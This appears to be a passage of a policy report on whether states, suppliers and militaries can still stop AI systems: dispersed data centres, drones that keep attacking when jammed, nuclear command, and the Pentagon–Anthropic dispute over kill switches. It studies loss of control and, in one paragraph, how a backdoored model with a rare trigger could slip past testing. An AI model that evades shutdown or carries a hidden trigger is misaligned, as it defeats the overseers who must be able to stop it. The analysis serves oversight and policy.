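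| Owner, 0.99 at each site | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Dispersal hinders the enemy more than the owner here, so a state might reasonably choose it. But a fault in the stop order that hardly matters at one site becomes serious at five or ten. To have a 95% chance of stopping all five sites, the owner needs a stop order that works about 99% of the time at each.

The outcomes at the five sites are unlikely to be independent. If all five run the same software, one flaw could disable them all. In the extreme case they behave like a single site, and the enemy's chance goes back up to 80%. Bahrain lost two zones within weeks because both were within range of the same attacker. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, a separation that protects against a fire or a power failure much better than against a war.

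Correlation can help the owner for the same reason. If the order has a 95% chance of working at each site but either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the owner stops the system 95% of the time, compared with 77% if failures were independent. But a war adds more ways for the order to fail everywhere. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attack destroys the only headquarters able to send it. The 77% then falls to 54%, and the 95% falls to 67%. The owner has the least control during an attack, when the AI is also most likely to do something its owner wants to stop.

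Having time for a second attempt improves the owner's chances. If the first order fails and the owner can make a second, independent attempt at each site, for instance by sending an engineer, the chance of stopping each site rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of stopping all five rises to about 99%. A second attempt helps little if the system does its damage within minutes. A stop channel that only the owner can use would help more, if it survived the attack.

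### When stopping the AI stops the service

An owner may have a reliable off switch but be afraid to use it. If an AI balances the electricity grid and no one can take over, stopping it would cause a blackout. The system would be at degree 1 on the five-degree scale because the owner can stop it, but it might run for years after officials began to doubt it.

The Gulf strikes gave some idea of what a shutdown could disrupt. When the Amazon sites went down, services also failed at several large UAE banks, two payments companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. These failures came from losing ordinary computing, but switching off an AI that ran payments or power could have similar effects. The UAE seems likely to become more dependent on such systems. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, says the campus's first phase will be able to connect every government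 agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models.

Suppose that switching off an AI that runs a power grid would cause 100 units of damage through blackouts, while leaving it running with a serious fault would cause 500. If switching it off prevents all the damage from the fault, officials who weigh the two harms should do so only when they think the chance of such a fault is above 20%. They would leave it running even if that chance were one in six. If engineers could run the grid without the AI, so that switching it off caused only 20 units of damage, the threshold would fall to 4%.

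The owner's control over an essential service depends heavily on whether the service can keep running after the AI stops. A government can keep staff who know how to run the grid by hand, retain older control software, or have the AI advise human operators instead of replacing them. All of these cost money and look wasteful while the AI is working well. Operators also lose their skills without practice, so a fallback that worked when the AI was installed may fail ten years later unless the utility regularly runs the grid with the AI switched off. A working fallback also makes the AI a less attractive target, because destroying it would no longer black out the country.

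## Can military AI still be recalled when it must work without a communications link?

Nobody can recall a drone once it has lost its radio link. It then follows whatever rule its makers or crew set before launch. If that rule is to return home, an enemy can turn the drone back by jamming it. A drone set to carry on keeps going despite jamming, but its owner can't stop it either. In Ukraine, both armies are moving towards drones that carry on. In missile defence and nuclear command, people still decide whether to fire, though they don't always use their power to refuse.

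### Jamming as an off switch

Jamming blocks a radio signal with noise. The pilot of a radio-controlled drone loses the camera picture and can no longer steer, so the enemy has in effect switched the drone off. Armies in Ukraine have responded in two ways. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control, though it limits the drone's range and can snag. Others carry software that recognises targets in the camera picture, so they can attack without a pilot.

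Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. One Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, can search for preset types of military target without human confirmation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with similar functions, but the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) says it is unclear how much people intervene in their final decisions. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

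These accounts describe what the drones can do, not how their crews set them up. A Saker Scout can apparently go on to attack after losing its link, but a crew might prefer it to turn back, and neither army has much reason to publish its settings.

A drone that has lost contact may also go somewhere its crew did not intend. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid mentions the possibility that Russian jamming had confused their autonomous systems. Jamming can also mislead ordinary satellite navigation, so the incident is weak evidence of a fault in target-selection software in particular.

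A drone without a communications link cannot be recalled after launch. Neither can an artillery shell, which armies have long accepted, but a gunner chooses where the shell will land, usually less than a couple of minutes before it does. A drone that searches for half an hour may find a bus on a road that was empty at launch, and the person who launched it will not know.

### Four rules for a lost link

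A designer can choose among roughly four rules for what a drone does when it loses contact.

| Rule | Main drawback for the owner | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | The enemy can end the mission by jamming, and may follow the drone back to its crew | Fail-safe |
| Hold position or land until the link returns | The battery runs down, and the enemy may capture the drone | Fail-safe |
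| Continue with the last order | Nobody can correct the order | Fail-deadly if the order was to attack |
| Attack anything that fits a preset description | Nobody chooses or checks the particular target | Fail-deadly |

The last two rules both defeat jamming, but they leave people with different amounts of control. Under "continue", a pilot may have picked out a particular tank before the video feed was lost, and the software only has to follow it for the last few hundred metres. Under "attack", a person has decided that tanks are targets, but the software decides what counts as a tank.

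Suppose an army launches 100 drones to attack along a road, and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them. All 100 will continue if they are programmed to attack without a link, but only 30 will if they are programmed to return when they lose contact. Suppose the army has programmed them to continue, and ten minutes later the commander learns that refugees are using the road and cancels the attack. The order reaches only the 30 drones still in contact. The other 70 keep searching for targets, so the enemy's jamming has determined how much of the attack the commander can call off.

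These drones are at degree 3 on the five-degree scale because their owner can stop them only while they are connected. Once the link is permanently lost, they are effectively at degree 5 until their batteries run out, which may take half an hour for a small drone. A ship or a data centre following the same rule could keep running for much longer.

The rule for lost contact can also change during a mission. A drone might turn back if it loses contact over its own side's territory, continue if it is already closing in on a target its pilot chose, and land when a timer runs out. Each condition gives the owner some control in advance, but only if the drone can still determine its position, and jamming often prevents that too.

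Stopping can be dangerous. If a missile-defence battery shuts down whenever it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy can jam its radios and then bomb whatever it was protecting. The battery therefore needs permission to fire by itself, and it often has very little time to decide.

### When people could refuse but don't

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, but the soldiers operating the battery could have held fire.

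The British board of inquiry found several reasons why they did not. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poorer picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

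The soldiers had good reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. But their case weakens the argument that a human veto makes an automated system safe. In the earlier retaliation example, the duty officer made the machine much safer by recognising most false alarms. A real officer may not recognise them if training, fear and a lack of other information all encourage agreement with the computer.

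AI decision support extends this problem to slower decisions. Britain is developing a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In a hypothetical example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, enemy drones get past a warship, data about them is sent automatically to a headquarters, and human "deciders" confirm the threat. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop decision software for Asgard, a rapid-targeting programme.

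People inside British defence disagree about how much this changes. According to UK Defence Journal, one senior policymaker called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of who has the authority to decide, but the people deciding will know the target mainly through what the software shows them, much as the Patriot soldiers did.

A recent American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be an example. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, that the strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, citing Bloomberg, adds that some staff at the responsible US command relied too much on the AI in Maven, the command's targeting system. Maven's supplier, Palantir, has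 since added a function that looks for errors human reviewers may have missed. This could prevent some mistakes, but it also gives reviewers another reason to assume that the software has already checked for errors.

### What is automated in American nuclear command

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, including analogue equipment from the Cold War. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the system's "always/never" requirements that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

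Computers were already processing air-defence radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites automatically detected the heat of missile launches. AI that learns from data is the new element, and the table shows where Hays places it.

| Task | What machines do or might do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Process sensor data automatically; AI to reduce false alarms is under study | Assess the warning |
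| Preparing options | AI might simulate how an adversary would react | Advise the president |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | No decision-making role | The president alone decides |
| Passing on the order | Carry it over several channels; AI might reroute messages around damage | Two people check that it is genuine |
| Arming and launch | Electronic locks on most weapons block unauthorised use | Crews carry out the order together |

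US Strategic Command is exploring AI that would speed up human decisions, but Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Secret programmes could go further than what is publicly known. The known US design is fail-safe in that a crew that hears nothing does not launch, because it has no valid order. Under Perimeter, by contrast, silence from the leadership is one of the conditions for retaliating.

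Whether a president can take back an order depends mostly on the weapon. Bombers can turn around if the recall reaches them. Land-based missiles cannot be disabled after launch, and submarines are hard to contact in wartime. AI changes none of this, but if it shortens the time before an order is given, it leaves less time for anyone to reconsider.

Hays sorts possible uses of AI by risk. The highest-risk group includes launching a strike without human approval, and the lowest includes predicting when an antenna will need repair. The middle group includes software that reroutes messages around damaged links, which might bypass an important decision-maker. Hays calls this a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. The decision-maker would then lose their veto without anyone having decided to remove it, much as failover between data centres can undo a shutdown.

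### What players did with a way into the enemy's command system

A cyberattack can also cut leaders off from their weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how people behave when this is possible. Their 580 players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and 16% had nuclear expertise. They formed 115 teams of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

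The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. The second group learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against their own NC3. The third group had an exploit and also learned that the neighbour had one, and the fourth group had no exploit and learned of none.

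| Share of teams | Neither | Own weakness only | Exploit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | 28% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
| Used the exploit, first crisis | – | – | 45% | About half as many |
| Used the exploit, second crisis | – | – | 82% | 92% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second crisis | 0% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

The exploit was so attractive that, in the second crisis, over 30% of the teams that had not been given one still included one in their plans. Many players thought it was less likely to escalate the conflict than other attacks because it was covert. But many teams planned to combine it with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

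The games do not support the common theory that a country with vulnerable nuclear command will fire early, before it loses the ability to fire. No team that had only a weakness in its nuclear command used nuclear weapons, and 60% of the players on those teams said in the first crisis that the weakness made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

But some vulnerable teams gave up control in another way. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. Under that plan, a cyberattack alone could set off a nuclear war, and so could a software fault that a commander mistook for a cyberattack.

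Schneider and colleagues don't say how many teams chose pre-delegation or automation, so the games show that people under pressure think of the idea, but not how often. The figures for nuclear use also come from few teams, with 21% being roughly six teams if the groups were about equal in size. The exploit was deliberately more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and nobody played the neighbour, so no team had to face the neighbour's response.

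A government has good reason to expect that a rival would exploit a weakness in its nuclear command. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which protect the link to leaders rather than remove the need for it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

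### Should Britain let machines choose targets?

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, which it argued were outdated. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, he said this was consistent with existing policy and pointed out that some British missiles can already find and hit targets with limited human intervention.

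Other NATO members are having a similar debate, according to Semafor, and the United States is pushing for fully autonomous weapons. The military case for them is strongest where jamming is heaviest. If one side's drones turn back when they lose contact and the enemy's drones attack anyway, the side with the stricter rule may lose soldiers as a result.

Opponents worry about harm to civilians and about who would be held responsible for a mistake. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, says the change could put significant pressure on the legal rules on responsibility, predictability and the protection of civilians. If a drone attacks the wrong target after losing contact, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officer who launched it could each blame the others.

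Britain's latest official statement, a parliamentary answer reported by UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, keeps the existing wording on human involvement. The defence minister Luke Pollard said that there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. Britain previously considered existing law sufficient, but it has now joined a UN consensus on preparing a new instrument on how the laws of war apply to such weapons.

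Pollard doesn't specify what counts as human involvement when a drone has no link. A drone like the Saker Scout might comply if an officer only has to set the type of target, the area and the time limit before launch, but it can't comply while jammed if a person has to approve each target. Carns would allow exceptions in rare circumstances, but if losing contact is one of them, an enemy can trigger the exception by jamming the link.

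## Are states already taking the off switch away from suppliers?

States are already using AI systems that their suppliers can no longer stop, which is degree 2 on the five-degree scale. The evidence for this is better than for any higher degree. The US Defense Department was running Anthropic's Claude models on those terms before their dispute in 2026, which was largely about the influence Anthropic still had.

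### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

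In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

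Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic representatives on 24 February 2026. He told them that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation.

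### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Officials argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote in a memorandum that it might try to disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court in California that this was reasonably likely. His second declaration, filed a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

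The evidence strongly contradicted the original claim. Anthropic hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and after that Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. Most of this comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it in its argument.

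So Anthropic had no off switch for the Pentagon's Claude, though it had other kinds of influence.

| What a supplier might do | Could Anthropic do it to the Pentagon's Claude? | What the Pentagon could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a running model | No, on the unrebutted evidence | Keep the present arrangement |
| Change the model's behaviour later | Only by supplying a new model | Test the new model or keep the old one |
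| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Yes | Ask for different training or change supplier |
| Forbid some uses by contract | Yes, but with no technical means of enforcement | Insist on "all lawful uses" |
| Stop supplying new models | Yes, unless the law compelled it to continue | Keep a second supplier or build its own |

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. By his account, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. This is the closest thing in the dispute to a supplier's off switch, but it would have worked only if the Pentagon made the call, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

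The worry about updates is more reasonable. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a saboteur trained a model to fail on one prompt in 100,000. Testers who tried 10,000 typical prompts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but a department that sent the model a million prompts a month would get about ten failures a month. A saboteur could also tie the failure to a particular phrase that testers wouldn't think to try. However, any company's model carries this risk, and Judge Rita Lin pointed out that many defence IT vendors could attempt something similar.

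### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to bring two cases. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the first of the two laws covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and did not accuse the company of bad intentions. The judges noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the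 company would design the model to refuse work the department considered authorised. Anthropic had told the same court in April that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported, but the majority's reasoning did not depend on its having one.

The majority took "otherwise manipulate", a phrase in the law, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic argues that this reading would presumptively cover every government contractor. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think that a company creates a supply chain risk by openly enforcing its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority's view stands, a company that openly builds a refusal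 into a military model may face the same penalty as one that hides a fault in it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

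Michael said on television in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield. Those exclusions are much broader than the two restrictions described in the California ruling, so his account of what the company refused deserves some caution.

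### Fear of a foreign switch

A foreign supplier poses an additional problem, because its government may order it to stop. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, some Europeans asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office said the aircraft had no kill switch, Belgian and Swiss defence officials also dismissed the idea, and no public evidence contradicts them.

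But Washington may not need a kill switch, because most F-35 buyers depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Without them the jets could still take off, but they would become harder to repair and easier to shoot down. Israel negotiated the right to install some of its own systems, which reduces its dependence but doesn't end it.

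China raised a similar concern about AI chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and that adding them would give hackers something to exploit. The regulator published no technical proof, and China had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The main US bill at the time would have required chips to verify their location, not to shut down on command. Still, Nvidia could not easily prove that its chips had no kill switch, for much the same reason that a state cannot prove it has no hidden override on a retaliation system.

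The American order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the fear of a cut-off more strongly than either of these disputes does. Anthropic could cut off its ordinary customers but not the Pentagon, because it could not reach the Pentagon's copy of Claude. A government that wants the same protection therefore needs the model's files on machines it controls, or a contract that guarantees it those files.

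Some European governments had begun to act on this fear before June. A draft of the European Commission's 2025 strategy for using AI warned that others could use Europe's dependence on foreign AI as a weapon. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to use its models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement greatly reduces the risk that an American order would stop the ministry's AI, but the ministry still depends on American-designed chips. If exports stopped, chips already in French data centres would keep working, but the ministry would have trouble replacing them or adding more.

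### Does the state keep its own switch?

Removing a supplier's switch usually leaves the state's own switch in place. If the government with the four cyber-defence sites holds the only copies of its model, its engineers can shut them down without asking the supplier, and no foreign government can countermand the order. An enemy also has one fewer target, because it can no longer steal the supplier's switch or coerce the supplier into using it.

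The US government kept the ability to switch Claude off, but found it hard to use. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days. Freedom Bunker reports that the Pentagon had also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had no power to keep Claude running, and the removal was slow because the Pentagon depended on it.

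Suppliers argue that they should keep some kind of stop because they understand how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed limits on knowledge of the models and was not second-guessing how it conducts operations. A supplier may also object to a use that is legal only because the law is out of date, when nobody in the chain of command has much reason to.

Governments reply that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is a strong argument against letting a company stop a model during a battle, but a weaker one against restrictions the company states before a contract is signed, because the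 government can then buy from someone else.

A government can also reject a supplier's veto and still let the supplier raise concerns, but the Pentagon did not welcome questions either. An Anthropic executive had asked another software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the question as a sign of hostility. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so such conversations were one of the few ways it could learn that something had gone wrong. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer to avoid asking such questions.

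A state that builds its own model gains the supplier's power to switch it off, but it also has to find faults, train replacements and monitor how the model behaves. The people who do this work may answer to the same minister who wants the system to stay on. The four-site government could instead give the work to an independent inspectorate with access to the logs and the authority to order a halt. Otherwise the government will have more control over its AI but may be slower to notice when it needs to intervene.

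Owning the model also lets a state leave out refusals that a supplier would have trained into it. A state that wanted an automated retaliation system would need to do this, because the system would be useless if the model refused to attack. It would also want to ensure that no company could cancel the retaliation. But a ministry that only wants its translation software to survive a trade dispute also has good reason to shut out the supplier, so a move to degree 2 is weak evidence that a state intends to go further.

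## What holds states back from giving up control?

Self-interest restrains states more than any rule does. A leader who can still switch a system off can correct a mistake, offer the enemy a ceasefire and stop rivals at home from using the weapons against him. Written rules mostly cover nuclear weapons or other arms, and no binding rule deals specifically with automated cyber retaliation or hardened data centres. But self-interest is least dependable as a restraint when a ruler expects to lose a war and may come to trust a machine more than his officers.

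### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never requirements for nuclear weapons a dilemma, because a measure that helps with one often hurts the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if nobody is left to send the code.

Suppose each officer carries out a genuine launch order 95% of the time and acts on a false one 1% of the time, and that officers' errors are independent. The table shows what happens under different rules about who must act.

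| Who must act | Genuine order carried out | False order carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two officers | 90% | 0.01% |
| Either of two officers | 99.75% | 2% |
| Any two of three officers | 99.3% | 0.03% |

With two officers, the state has to choose which kind of failure to reduce. Adding a third lets it reduce both, but the state then has to find three people it trusts and keep them alive and in contact during an attack.

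Removing the off switch favours "always" (the weapon fires whenever it is needed) over "never" (it does not fire at any other time). This is a bad trade-off for most of a weapon's life, because a state may need the weapon to fire once or not at all, but must keep it from firing on every other day.

### Why leaders keep the switch

A leader who can stop an attack can offer to end it in return for a ceasefire, a withdrawal or his own survival. He can't make that offer if nobody can stop the AI system once it has started. This matters more for cyber retaliation than for a nuclear strike, because a cyber campaign may last for months.

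Rulers also worry that officers given authority in advance, in case the leader dies, might misuse it while he is alive. Suppose a ruler sees a 1% chance each year of a decapitation strike and thinks such pre-delegation would halve it. If it also adds more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a coup, it makes him less safe, even if it makes his country safer.

The people who maintain such a machine could plot against the ruler, even if the machine itself would not. Someone has to write its software, hold its keys and decide what counts as the loss of the leadership. The ruler probably can't check this work himself, so he would depend on a few engineers instead of a few generals. Anyone who captured the control room might also gain control of a weapon that the rest of the army could not switch off.

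Even so, a ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer to rely on software. Officers can refuse an order, as most Soviet commanders effectively did when they received the mistaken preliminary instruction in the 1970s. They may also want to make a deal with the enemy to save themselves. Software can't be bribed or frightened, though someone may be able to alter it.

Such a ruler might also want the machine to protect him from his own officers. If it treated his death as the start of an attack, anyone planning to kill him would risk a war. He could keep a personal off switch that no one else in the government had, and his successors would inherit a degree 5 system. No public evidence shows that a ruler has built such a system. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation may reflect a similar motive.

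### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so a person does not have to approve every target. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive does not require this of all of them.

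The directive does require clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which are part of the directive, also call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither requirement helps much once an enemy has jammed the link. A third requirement, which doesn't depend on the link, is that a weapon must break off or ask an operator before continuing if it can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A drone that searches a permitted area for half an hour could therefore comply even though nobody can recall it.

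The directive also reflects the always/never dilemma. It tells designers to minimise failures, but under its glossary this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Exceptions include weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". A waiver leaves the design requirements in force but removes the main point at which someone outside the programme would ask whether the weapon can be stopped.

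The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have appeared.

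Pentagon targeting doctrine suggests the revision might allow more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon changed the doctrine in April without announcing it. In the new version, the Pentagon expects AI to start actions while people monitor them, and warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast rather than an order, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

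Congress may set a stricter standard. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require methods for human intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test whether the systems work as expected faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. By mid-November the Senate and the House had not agreed on a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

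The draft would also ban autonomous systems and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Existing law is weaker. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

The proposed ban would probably rule out the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin suggested, though they could argue that the president had made the decision in advance. It would not rule out an American version of Perimeter in which AI interpreted the sensor data and officers gave the order. It also would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

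### What states have promised one another

The United States has also promoted a standard for other countries. Its February 2023 version, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called on states to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives deactivation as one example of how a state might respond to such behavior, so a state can endorse the declaration without promising an off switch. The final text also dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

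The declaration is not legally binding. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reports that 32 states had endorsed it as of 1 November 2023 and that more joined soon afterwards. Neither China nor Russia was among the 32.

According to the White House, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024. That wording still allows AI to detect an attack, recommend a response and route the order. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, as one to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement has no means of verification, and no other nuclear state is party to it.

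The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including any that use AI (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and the states that would have to make any changes are the nuclear weapons states, all of which abstained or voted against it, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

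Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI. American diplomats warned that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only arranged informal discussions. According to the United Nations, it passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those voting against.

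A government can intend to keep people in charge and still refuse to let other states define what that involves, so these votes don't mean that the nuclear powers want machines to decide.

### What China and Russia say about stopping

China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. One is that nobody can terminate it once it has started, which closely matches degree 5. The paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time.

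The definition is narrow. The other four features include lethality and an ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to count, a state could build one that nobody can stop and keep it outside the definition by making it unable to learn. Software that shuts down banks might also fall outside it because it isn't designed to kill.

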